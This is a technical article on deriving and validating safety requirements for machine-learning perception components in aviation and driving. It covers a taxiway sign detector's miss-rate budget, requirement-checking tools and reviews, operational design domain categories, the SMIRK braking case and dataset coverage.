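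A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur when there are very many opportunities and each is unlikely to produce one, such as the number of calls to an emergency line in an hour. It approximates the binomial well under those conditions, but twelve images with a miss rate of 19 per cent do not meet them. The Poisson distribution also gives a small probability to the impossible outcome of thirteen misses in twelve images.

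With a threshold of five and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives about 4 unconfirmed signs in 10,000. This is twice the budget per taxi operation and equals the budget before it was halved to account for two signs per flight.

The choice of distribution alone cannot explain the difference. If the number of misses followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, eight or more misses would occur in about 25 of 10,000 sequences, so using that distribution directly would have led to a stricter limit on the network. Pai considers both choices weakly justified. The disagreement shows why a reviewer must be able to repeat the calculation behind a derived requirement, because 10 and 19 per cent both look like plausible miss rates and a reviewer cannot tell from the figures alone that one exceeds the budget.

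### When misses come in clusters

Successive images of a sign are not independent, because the light, the weather and the sign itself hardly change in the 1.2 seconds it takes to capture twelve images.

The report *CoDANN II*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two situations in which a network makes a large error on an image. The error may be isolated, so that changing a single pixel could remove it. An error on the next, slightly different image is then no more likely than usual. Or the network may be operating where it had little training data or where the task is harder, in which case errors are likely to continue from one image to the next. A sign against a low sun could easily belong to the second case.

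*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) analyzes a similar function in a car, where a network detects obstacles and a controller brakes. In its model, the chance of detection depends on the distance to the obstacle and on whether the network detected it in the preceding images.

Distance is the less serious of these two complications. As long as misses are independent and average 10 per cent over the sequence, varying the miss rate within the sequence does not make seven misses more likely than the binomial formula predicts. For example, if the network missed each of the first six images 20 per cent of the time and never missed the last six, its average miss rate would be 10 per cent, but seven misses could not occur. Dependence on earlier misses is more serious because it can make seven misses much more likely than the formula predicts.

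The network has an average miss rate of 10 per cent in each of the following cases, so it meets its per-image requirement. The budget is 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000.

| How the misses are distributed | Unconfirmed signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent, with the same rate for every sign | 0.5 |
| Rate differs between signs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points | 1.8 |
| Rate differs between signs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points | 22 |
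| Half the images missed for 1 sign in 100, and 9.6 per cent for the rest | 39 |
| All the images missed for 1 sign in 10, and none for the rest | 1,000 |
| Exactly seven images missed for about 17 signs in 100, and none for the rest | 1,714 |

The second and third rows assume that the miss rate across signs follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. Within each sign's sequence, misses are independent, as in the fourth row. Even so, modest differences between signs are enough to use up the budget. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the network might miss 7 per cent of the images of one sign and 13 per cent of another. That would be very uniform performance for a camera working outdoors.

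The last row is the worst possible case, and it follows from Markov's inequality. The average number of misses per sequence is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. If more than 1.2/7 of the sequences contained seven or more misses, those sequences alone would raise the average above 1.2. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{at least 7 misses}) \le \frac{12 \times 0.1}{7} \approx 0.17$$

This bound does not assume independence. A network can therefore miss 1 image in 10, as the requirement allows, and still leave the component unable to confirm 17 per cent of signs, more than 800 times its allowed failure rate.

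By the same inequality, the miss rate would have to be at most 7 × 0.0002/12, or about 1 image in 8,600, to guarantee that the budget is met however the misses cluster. Pai's figure of 1 in 10 is nearly a thousand times more lenient, and the difference is justified by assuming that images taken a tenth of a second apart are independent.

### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai concedes that the images are correlated, so the binomial model's assumption of independence does not hold, but replies that the model serves only to set the requirements. Verification must use realistic sequences of correlated images, and the component must meet all ten requirements on them.

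This reply works for the system as a whole. One of the ten requirements is the budget itself, fewer than 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If engineers test the component on complete, realistic approaches to signs and get convincing evidence that it meets this limit, the probability model used during design no longer matters. A network that misses every sign against a low sun would fail the test, whatever its average miss rate.

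Pai also argues, more strongly, that any network that meets or exceeds requirements derived from random behaviour will meet the safety objective too. Pai reasons that a deterministic network can at best always succeed and at worst always fail. Random behaviour lies between the two, so requirements derived from it should represent the tolerable worst case.

This argument holds only because the list includes the budget. The cases in the table show that the network's requirements do not imply the budget. A network with a 10 per cent miss rate can also behave much worse than it would if its misses were independent.

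A miss rate of 10 per cent is also not necessary. If the network missed every second image, its miss rate would be 50 per cent, but the component would still confirm every sign because six of the twelve answers would be detections. The 10 per cent figure is better understood as a design target, which developers can use to judge roughly how good the network should be before they pay for a more expensive test of the component. A network far short of the target is unlikely to pass that test.

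The main weakness in Pai's reply is the amount of data that test requires. Measuring recall on individual images requires relatively little, because each labelled image counts as a result. In a test of the budget, the twelve images of an approach together count as one result, and a thousand approaches to the same sign on the same afternoon provide much less information than a thousand spread over airports and seasons. Developers who have enough images to check the network but too few separate encounters to check the component may be tempted to use the binomial formula to make up for the missing encounters. Pai explicitly rules this out because it would bring the false assumption back into verification.

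Pai gives a further reason for confidence, which is that the budget for the ML component is conservative in one respect. The braking system has a single channel, so the failure of any part disables the whole chain. An architecture with a second, different source of information could allow each part a larger budget. But correlation can increase the number of missed signs by a factor of hundreds, and choosing the single-channel architecture, the least favourable one, does not provide a margin that large.

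Developers could make the requirement on the network more informative by limiting its miss rate separately in each important condition. EASA and Daedalean recommend checking average errors over subsets of the operating conditions, so that good performance in most of them does not hide poor performance in the rest. If the network missed at most 12.4 per cent of images in every relevant condition, such as clear light, rain and dusk, and misses were independent within each condition, the component would meet its budget in each condition and therefore in any mixture of them.

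Defining conditions narrowly enough is still difficult. Two signs in the same rain may differ in dirt or background, and the network may consistently miss one of them. If conditions are narrowed until every approach to a sign is a separate condition, the engineers are back to testing whole approaches.

Developers could also replace the binomial formula with a model that includes memory, as the car braking study does. They could then also limit the chance that one miss follows another. Choosing realistic values for such a model would require data from a trained network, whereas Pai's method gives a target before training. A sensible compromise would be to start with the binomial target, measure how strongly misses cluster in the first trained version, and tighten the target accordingly.

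EASA and Daedalean favour limiting the network to single images and using established filtering and tracking methods, which engineers understand better, to handle changes over time. These methods also rely on assumptions about errors, usually that they are uncorrelated between successive measurements. Someone still has to verify that assumption for the network's output or choose a method that does not need it.

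### False alarms and disturbed images

Pai's calculation covers only taxi operations in which a No Entry sign is present, and it assumes that the network could not mistake any other object in the surroundings for one. Pai leaves false alarms for future work and notes that the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

The omission matters because the limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour covers both kinds of alert malfunction, false alarms and missed signs. Any share of the limit needed for false alarms leaves less for missed signs.

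False alarms also have many more opportunities to occur. The network has about a second to recognise a sign, but it can falsely report one at any time while the aircraft is moving. At ten images per second, a ten-minute taxi produces 6,000 images, or 500 separate sequences of twelve. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 1 image out of 10, and these errors were independent, the component would confirm a false sign in about 5 of 10,000 sequences. Roughly a quarter of these taxi operations would therefore have at least one false alert. A false detection rate equal to the permitted miss rate would be far too high.

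Raising the confirmation threshold from six to seven would cut these false confirmations by a factor of about ten, but it would also lower the permitted miss rate from 12.4 to about 8 per cent. Developers need a limit for each kind of error before they can set the threshold properly. Pai suggests extending the binomial model to a multinomial one, which allows more than two outcomes per image and could include false detections and signs mistaken for other signs.

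The requirements do not yet cover robustness either. Pai assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, that no data are corrupted on the way to the flight warning system, and that pre-processing makes no harmful changes. A water drop on the lens or a vibrating mount could make some of these assumptions false and affect all twelve images of a sign at once.

Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness separately from generalisation. Pai prefers to treat a failure on a disturbed image as a sign that developers did not adequately define the ODD or its distribution of inputs. The ODD would include abnormal and extreme inputs, and the permitted generalisation error would be divided between robustness failures and ordinary errors on unfamiliar images.

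This would keep all failures within one budget, but it would use some of the margin. If developers reserved 0.02 of the permitted 0.124 for disturbed images, only 0.104 would remain for ordinary errors, barely above the 0.1 allowed in the test. A single average would also give little weight to rare disturbances. If a smeared lens affects 1 taxi operation in 1,000 and makes the network miss every image, it leaves 10 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, five times the budget. Yet it adds only 0.001 to the average miss rate, which a test of recall is unlikely to reveal.

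## How can one show that the safety requirements are the right ones?

The ten requirements for the sign detector depend on assumptions that no test of the detector can check, for instance that a pilot reacts within 3 seconds and that a flight encounters two No Entry signs. If an assumption is wrong, the aircraft may enter a closed taxiway even though the network meets all ten requirements. It is better to find such faults before collecting data, because the model will otherwise learn them from the labelled images.

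According to Agogino and colleagues, a good set of requirements should express what its writers meant, cover everything important, contain no conflicts, and be verifiable. Software can often check for conflicts. Judging the first two properties requires knowledge of airports, pilots and weather, so developers need other sources of evidence for them.

### Tracing and expert review

Engineers can find gaps and possible mistakes by tracing requirements from one level to the next. A higher-level requirement without links has nothing at the lower level to support it, and a lower-level requirement without links is either a derived requirement or a mistake.

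Agogino and colleagues apply the same idea to the ODD. Every requirement on an ML component should refer to at least one ODD parameter, and every parameter should appear in at least one requirement. If the sign detector's ODD includes wet taxiways but no requirement mentions them, the developers may have missed a requirement.

The result is a table of links that an independent engineer can check. A link shows that somebody connected two statements, but the lower-level one may still be too weak to ensure the higher-level one. For example, the limit of 1 missed image in 10 is linked to the budget for missed signs, yet a network can meet the limit and still exceed the budget if its misses cluster.

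People who know the subject have to judge whether a requirement is strong enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how Borg, Henriksson and colleagues reviewed the requirements of SMIRK, an open-source program that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. They used a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure for finding faults in documents. Each reviewer received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, then read the document alone. Two weeks later, the reviewers met the document's writers, went through the whole document and compared findings. The writers made corrections, which the reviewers who had raised each issue then checked.

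The inspection found two missing requirements. SMIRK had to recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance, and the specification had mentioned neither.

Separate reading also allows an estimate of how many faults remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If one reviewer finds *n*<sub>1</sub> faults, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

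$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10. If both found 8 of the same faults, the estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14. If they share only 4, the estimated total rises to 30, of which they have found 18.

The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. A fault that none of them would think of does not affect the estimate. SMIRK's reviewers all worked in automotive research and development, so they probably tended to miss some of the same faults.

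### Requirements that cannot all be met

Two requirements can each be sensible and still conflict. Engineers call a set of requirements consistent if at least one course of events satisfies all of them. They call it realisable if the component can satisfy all of them whatever inputs its environment supplies. Realisability is the stricter condition, so a consistent set may not be realisable.

Suppose the sign detector has these two requirements:

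- Confirm a sign within 0.4 seconds of the first image that shows it.
- Confirm a sign only after detecting it in at least six images.

The first requirement gives the crew time to stop, and the second prevents false alarms. The pair is consistent, because an aircraft that never meets a sign violates neither requirement. But the pair is unrealisable, because the camera takes only ten images per second. The sixth image of a sign arrives 0.5 seconds after the first, so the detector must confirm any sign that appears either too late or on too few detections.

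Such a conflict is hard to spot by reading through a hundred requirements. NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) searches for conflicts automatically. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English, with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. The first requirement above might read "Whenever signVisible the detector shall within 0.4 seconds satisfy signConfirmed". FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true and when, and checks whether the whole set of requirements is realisable. If it is not, FRET identifies the smallest groups of conflicting requirements and displays a sequence of events that leads to the conflict.

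The NASA report's examples include two requirements for a neural network that calculates a number. Its output must never exceed 1.1, and it must be within 0.01 of the true value when the inputs match the reference data. If the true value is 1.2, the output must be at least 1.19 to meet the second requirement, which violates the first. Both requirements can always be met only if the true value never exceeds 1.11.

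A realisability check therefore depends on the engineers' description of the environment, which also needs validation. The engineers also have to decide how to repair requirements that fail the check. For the sign detector, they could allow more time, accept fewer detections or install a faster camera, and each choice affects safety differently.

The check also cannot reveal that a requirement means something other than its author intended. In another example from the report, an aircraft near the right-hand edge of a runway must not keep moving to the right for an extended time. The formal version applies when the aircraft's heading error exceeds a limit, and requires that error not to grow for a set period. It does not include the aircraft's position, so an aircraft that holds a steady heading to the right can leave the runway without violating the formula.

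FRET's simulator can expose this problem. The user draws how each quantity changes over time and sees at each moment whether the requirement holds. A user who tried a steady heading to the right would notice the problem at once, but would have to think of trying it.

When Agogino and colleagues wrote, FRET could express requirements that contain probabilities, such as a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, but could not check whether they were realisable. Requirements on data, such as that the images should cover all relevant terrain, usually had no formal version.

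### Trying the requirements out in scenarios

Scenario-based assessment begins with how people will use the system. Engineers describe typical operations, then use hazard analysis to add failures, unusual events and changes in the ODD parameters. They work out how well each part must perform in each scenario and whether the scenarios together meet the safety target. A functional hazard assessment, by comparison, starts from the aircraft's functions and may miss problems that arise from how an airport operates.

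For example, the requirements on the sign detector assume that a sign comes into view 85 metres away. Suppose a parked fuel truck hides the sign until the aircraft is 60 metres away. At 30 knots the aircraft travels about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes, so it passes the sign even if the network recognises it instantly. If this happened in 1 taxi operation in 500, warnings would come too late ten times as often as the budget allows for missed signs.

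This can be fixed by taxiing more slowly, but not by improving the network. Below about 22 knots, 60 metres is enough to collect twelve images, react and stop. The scenario therefore leads to a new requirement on taxiing speed, or a new restriction on where crews may rely on the system.

Simulation lets engineers try many such scenarios, and they can begin before anyone has trained a model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests building a simulated system that obeys the requirements and observing what happens. For the sign detector, this could be a simple program written to miss 1 image in 10, first at random and then in clusters. If the simulated aircraft enters closed taxiways even though every requirement holds, the requirements are too weak.

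The scenarios need their own justification. The figure of 1 in 500 would have to be based on evidence such as airport layouts or recordings of ground traffic. A list that engineers compile from memory will contain the events they already worry about. Accident reports and interviews with pilots can add others, but no one will ever be able to show that the list is complete.

Evidence from a simulation should include a comparison with measurements from real roads or taxiways, at least for the effects on which the conclusion depends. In SMIRK's simulator, nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there, so the tests include no unforeseen objects. All simulated pedestrians also have the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of their system tests.

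### Finding where a number matters

Many requirements contain a number chosen early on, such as how far an aircraft may stray from the runway centreline. A statistical stand-in model, or surrogate model, can help engineers see whether safety changes sharply near that number.

NASA's SYSAI tool builds one by experiment. It runs the system, or a simulation of it, under chosen conditions and records the outcome. It then fits a simple model that predicts the outcome under other conditions, selects the conditions where another run would most improve the prediction, and repeats. This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination of conditions.

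Agogino and colleagues describe its use on the network that follows a runway centreline and performed badly in the afternoon. One analysis varied the aircraft's initial distance from the centreline and its initial heading error, and mapped the combinations from which the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the line. A requirement that sets separate limits for distance and heading error describes a rectangle on such a map. The safe region usually isn't a rectangle, so the requirement will tend to forbid some safe combinations or permit some unsafe ones.

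A second analysis varied the permitted deviation and recorded how often the aircraft complied. Where compliance changes steeply with the limit, tightening the limit slightly turns many successes into failures, so the choice of limit needs careful justification.

In a third analysis, the engineers placed a black rectangle on different parts of the camera image to imitate dirt on the lens. As expected, the system was sensitive to dirt near the middle of the runway at the horizon, but it was also unexpectedly sensitive to dirt close to the aircraft's front wheel. A developer could use this result to write a requirement to detect obstructions in that area, which a reviewer working only from documents would be unlikely to have proposed.

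The method can also show that a requirement is stricter than necessary. The engineers compared two networks that estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other made substantial errors far out on the other side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily, because the controller tolerated their errors. A tight limit on network error would have ruled out both networks without making the aircraft safer.

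A stand-in model can miss a small unsafe region that none of the runs hit, and it contains no information about conditions the engineers never varied. The engineers should check its predictions against new runs, particularly near its predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Agogino and colleagues also call for evidence that the data used to build the model represent the intended operation.

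### Validating the ODD

The ODD needs validation as much as any other requirement. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and reserves "ODD" for the part that contains AI. The ODD can be narrower or wider than the operational domain. Developers may widen it on purpose, for instance by training a runway detector on images from slightly beyond its working range to improve its behaviour near the limit of that range.

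*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups ODD parameters by whether they describe the environment, the operation of the aircraft or the health of the system. System health is easy to forget, and an ODD that lists weather and altitude in detail may not state whether the model has to work with an ageing camera.

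Their main example is a function used during take-off, whose ODD covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off, so either the function is not for them, and its documents should say so, or the ODD is too narrow. The developers also have too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD begins at sea level while the component's extends below it. Someone must then decide what the component does at airports below sea level, where it cannot use the model.

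To find such faults systematically, Kaakai and colleagues classify data by their relation to the ODD. Agogino and colleagues add a category called singularity. The runway examples below assume a detector whose ODD has two parameters, distance from the runway (0.5 to 5 kilometres) and the sun's angle above the horizon (10 to 60 degrees).

| Category | Meaning | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | A runway 2 km away, with the sun at 40 degrees |
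| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | A runway 5 km away, with the sun at 40 degrees |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | A runway 5 km away, with the sun at 10 degrees |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A runway 2 km away at night |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, but outside if the ODD had all the parameters it needs | A snow-covered runway 2 km away, when the detector is not meant for snow but the ODD does not mention it |
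| Inlier | Inside only because of a data-handling error | A runway 10 km away, recorded as 1 km away because of a misplaced decimal point |
| Singularity | Inside, but the model need not give a stable answer | The corner of a runway at the very edge of the picture, where a slight camera movement takes it out of view |

The categories suggest different remedies. A novelty means that the ODD lacks a parameter. An outlier that the system was supposed to handle, such as a runway under a winter sun 5 degrees above the horizon, means that a parameter's range is too narrow. An inlier means that the data must be corrected. Developers should treat corner cases that cannot occur as outliers. One example is an aircraft standing still for take-off at 15,000 feet, where Kaakai and colleagues assume there are no runways.

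Novelties are the most dangerous because they pass a check of the input against the ODD. In the take-off example, the ODD contains altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number. The model receives an altitude and Mach number that are within the ODD, but its response is wrong for that temperature. Engineers who knew enough to detect this condition in operation would already have included temperature in the ODD.

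Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover these errors during testing, during validation of the ODD or from service records. The best way to guard against novelties is to search thoroughly for parameters at the start. Engineers can trace the parameters to the system's requirements, ask pilots what makes a runway hard to see, and use a hazard analysis to work out what each omitted condition would do. When the paper appeared, the aviation standards contained no process for validating an ODD, and the committee preparing the new joint standard had adopted the categories in its groundwork. Whether a dataset covers the ODD is a separate question.

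Agogino and colleagues call the categories complete because every possible input falls into one of them. Any division into inside and outside is complete in this sense, but the list of parameters can still be incomplete, as the snow-covered runway shows.

### From braking a car to recognising a pedestrian

Car developers face the same task with different standards, and two published cases show the steps in detail. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) studies a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians. SMIRK's developers adapted some of that study's requirements to emergency braking, following AMLAS, a University of York method for developing an ML component together with the argument for its safety.

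AMLAS begins with the safety requirements that the system's engineers have allocated to the component. Developers translate them into requirements on the model. These requirements must cover performance and robustness, and must address the errors that matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less harmful than misreading it as 70, though both count as one error in an ordinary accuracy figure.

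| Level | Self-driving car at a crossing | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop if a pedestrian is crossing | Start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| ML component | From 50 m away, identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position | Identify pedestrians when a collision is less than 4 seconds away, and reject false detections that do not resemble the training data |
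| Performance | Miss an object in at most 1 of 5 images; locate pedestrians within 50 cm | Within 80 m: 93 per cent accuracy, at most 1 false detection per 1,000 images, at most 1 miss in 5 images for 99 per cent of sequences, position within 50 cm. Within 50 m: at most 7 per cent missed |
| Robustness | Work throughout the ODD and despite specified component failures | Work throughout the ODD, whatever a pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance |

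The words "if, and only if" in SMIRK's vehicle-level requirement reflect two hazards. One is failing to brake for a pedestrian, which the requirement to identify pedestrians addresses. This can kill, but the driver can still brake. The other is braking for no reason, which the requirement to reject false detections addresses. This can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

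AMLAS then requires developers to check the model's requirements against the intent of the allocated ones, usually through expert review or simulation, and to document the results in a validation record. The safety argument must cite these results and justify the choice of validation method. The argument assumes that the allocated requirements are themselves correct, which the wider safety case for the vehicle has to show. SMIRK's validation record is the Fagan inspection.

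A useful validation record gives the reasoning behind each number so that readers can check it. Gauerhof and colleagues do this for nearly all of their numbers. They assume that a car braking from 60 km/h on a damp road loses 20 km/h per second, and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. But a car that slows steadily at this rate stops in 3 seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in 3 seconds without slowing down, or its stopping distance if it lost only 10 km/h per second. The error is on the safe side, because it leaves 25 metres for recognition and reaction. It still matters, because recognising a pedestrian is harder at 50 metres than at 25, and someone who later corrected the calculation would remove a margin that nobody had written down.

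A number can also mean something different when developers reuse it in another system. The self-driving car takes 30 images per second, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image, so missing an object in one image out of five is harmless. SMIRK processes 10 images per second, so the same rule tolerates a gap three times as long. SMIRK's accuracy figure of 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests but, unlike Pai with missed signs, did not derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions.

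Tracing reveals further discrepancies in SMIRK. The specification allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3 per cent. In the final verification, the complete recognition component missed a pedestrian more than once in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it passed, although it would have failed the requirement as written.

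A second gap is in the distances the requirements cover. If the car is driving at its top permitted speed of 70 km/h and a pedestrian runs towards it at 15 km/h, they are 94 metres apart 4 seconds before a collision. The component should already recognise the pedestrian at that point, but the performance requirements only begin at 80 metres, when 3.4 seconds remain. That is probably enough time for braking, but a reviewer should want to see that reasoning in the record.

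Simulation also tested the requirements. In 25 encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was still travelling at almost its full 16 metres per second when it hit. The car and pedestrian took about a second to meet, and a second of hard braking normally removes much more speed than that. Something after the recognition, perhaps a delay in the brakes, probably contributed, and none of the requirements on the component could have prevented it.

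Neither collision violates the vehicle-level requirement, which SMIRK meets as long as it starts braking. Deciding whether this is acceptable is part of validation. The developers intended SMIRK to reduce the speed of collisions it cannot avoid, which is reasonable for a driver's aid, but a requirement could also state how much SMIRK must slow the vehicle and from what distance.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

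All these requirements use the word "pedestrian" without fully defining it. Gauerhof and colleagues define when a pedestrian is close to a crossing (within a metre), and SMIRK's developers exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road. These rules help, but they leave unclear whether the word covers someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a person half hidden behind a pushchair. "Runway" is just as hard to define, because a runway closed for repairs looks much like an open one, yet a landing system has to treat them differently.

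Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirements contain a semantic gap. Designers of a conventional system could leave much of this gap for the human driver to fill with judgement. When a model handles perception, developers have to make those judgements in advance, partly in writing and partly through the images they choose and label. This is convenient for common cases, but rare cases, which include most accidents, may appear in neither the written requirements nor the images.

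In SMIRK's simulated world, "pedestrian" is completely defined as any of the eight figures in the simulator's catalogue. The children in the catalogue are all boys, and the road workers are all men. The developers trained the network on three of the eight figures and kept three others for the final verification.

The final verification revealed a conflict between two of SMIRK's requirements. A second model rejects detections that look unlike the training data, so that SMIRK does not brake for cones and boxes. It rejected all the simple shapes in the test, but also some people, raising the number of missed pedestrians from 4,255 to 7,017. About nine tenths of the additional misses were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, presumably because his clothes were least like those of the training figures. SMIRK stayed within its 7 per cent limit on missed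 pedestrians, but no component can both reject everything unfamiliar and recognise people whatever their appearance, unless it has some other way to tell people from objects. A formal tool would not have found this conflict, because neither "pedestrian" nor "resembles the training data" has a definition it could use.

The way developers score detections can also differ from what they intend. SMIRK's tests counted a detection as false if the box around a pedestrian overlapped too little with the correct box. Many of the remaining false detections were of distant children, who occupy only a few pixels. Braking would have been appropriate in those cases, as Borg and colleagues note, so the score penalized behavior that the vehicle-level requirement demands.

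Developers can argue that their requirements are complete by showing how they searched for omissions, who took part, which accident records they used and how rarely recent reviews or trials have found anything new. They cannot prove it, because they would have to define everything the requirements ought to cover. MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated, had the same problem with operating conditions. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, the project found that judging completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena involved. The paper also reports criticism that some of EASA's objectives for learning assurance can be verified only by experiment and others not at all.

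A falling number of new discoveries is good reason for confidence only about the places and conditions people have examined. SMIRK could have run in its simulator for years without encountering a person in a wheelchair, because the catalogue its developers used did not contain one.

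## How can one show that the data represent the requirements?

Agogino and colleagues treat labelled examples as instances of the requirements on a model. On this view, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, and a missing image may mean that a requirement is missing.

Reviewers can read and discuss each of a hundred written requirements but not each of a million images, so they need evidence about the dataset as a whole. EASA lists the correctness, completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges that its machine learning guidance has to address.

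### The properties that data need

The definitions below follow the NASA report. The examples are for the sign detector.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a fault | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The data have the characteristics of the intended operation, in the same proportions | A tenth of taxiing takes place at dusk, but only 1 image in 1,000 shows dusk | Compare distributions |
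| Relevance | The data relate to the model's task and operating environment | The images show road signs seen from a car | Trace each data source to the intended function and the ODD |
| Completeness | The data cover the valid combinations of conditions in the ODD | No image shows a wet taxiway under a low sun | Measure coverage |
| Accuracy | Values and labels match reality | An annotator overlooked a distant sign | Audit the labels |
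| Balance | Each class has about the same number of examples | 99 images in 100 show no sign | Count the classes |

Balance conflicts with representativeness whenever one class is rare in operation. Most images from a taxiing aircraft show no sign, so a network trained on images in those proportions can score well by nearly always outputting "no sign". Developers may add images of signs until the classes are equal in size. This biases the dataset relative to operation, but Agogino and colleagues consider the bias desirable for classification because it counteracts the network's tendency to predict the common class.

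The same bias in the test data can make a network's reports look more reliable than they will be in operation. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of signs and reports a sign in 1 per cent of the images that have none. In a balanced test of 1,000 images, it makes 450 correct reports and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its reports are right. In operation, perhaps 1 image in 100 shows a sign. Among 10,000 images, the network then makes 90 correct reports and 99 false ones, so fewer than half of its reports are right. Developers can avoid overestimating reliability in this way by training on balanced data and testing on representative data, or by weighting the test results according to how often each class occurs in operation.

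### Covering the ODD

To measure completeness, engineers divide each ODD parameter into ranges and check which ranges, or combinations of ranges, appear in the data. Suppose the sign detector's ODD has five parameters: distance to the sign, height of the sun, water on the taxiway, dirt on the lens and wear of the sign. Each has four ranges, numbered from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

Four images can cover every range if all five parameters are in range 1 in the first image, in range 2 in the second, and so on. The developers could then truthfully report 100 per cent coverage, although no image would combine the lowest sun with the wettest taxiway.

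Covering every pair of ranges takes at least sixteen images, because any two parameters have 4 × 4 combinations. Sixteen are enough if they are chosen well, as in the following table. Each cell describes one image. Its row and column give the ranges for distance and sun, and its three numbers give the ranges for water, dirt and wear.

| | Sun 1 | Sun 2 | Sun 3 | Sun 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
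| Distance 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Distance 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Distance 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

For any two of the five parameters, each of the sixteen combinations occurs in exactly one image. But any three parameters have 64 combinations, and sixteen images can show only a quarter of them. The lowest sun and the wettest taxiway occur together only in the bottom left image, where the lens is fairly clean, so the data do not show how the network performs when the lens is also very dirty. All five parameters have 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations, of which the sixteen images contain 1.6 per cent, and ten such parameters would have more than a million.

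*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidance anticipates coverage of pairs of ODD parameters. Checking pairs can expose gaps. When NASA's researchers analysed the training data of a network that follows a runway centreline, they found no examples from towards the end of the runway except those with the aircraft close to the centreline. Pairwise coverage is still a weak minimum, because some failures occur only when three or more conditions combine.

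A stricter criterion requires the data to cover every relevant combination of input ranges. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing the network's five inputs into ranges gave about 55 million combinations. They then reduced two inputs, the network's previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, to a single value each, which left 192,000 combinations.

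The researchers next removed encounters that could not lead to a near collision. An aircraft climbing or descending at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 533 feet in 10 seconds. If the aircraft are 10 seconds from their closest approach and more than 633 feet apart in altitude, they cannot come within 100 feet of each other vertically. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart. The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The same data had covered 6,455 of the 192,000, so more than two thirds of the covered combinations had been removed.

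Low coverage was expected because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The list of missing combinations is useful because developers can turn it into new simulations. Removing combinations also requires evidence. Two aircraft moving apart are safe only if they keep moving apart. A network that wrongly advised one to reverse direction could cause a conflict, and a dataset without such encounters could not reveal the error. Likewise, VerticalCAS takes its previous advice as an input with nine possible values, and treating them as one leaves their effect unexamined.

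A combination also counts as covered once it contains a single data point, whether or not the network responds correctly there.

### Comparing the data with expected operation

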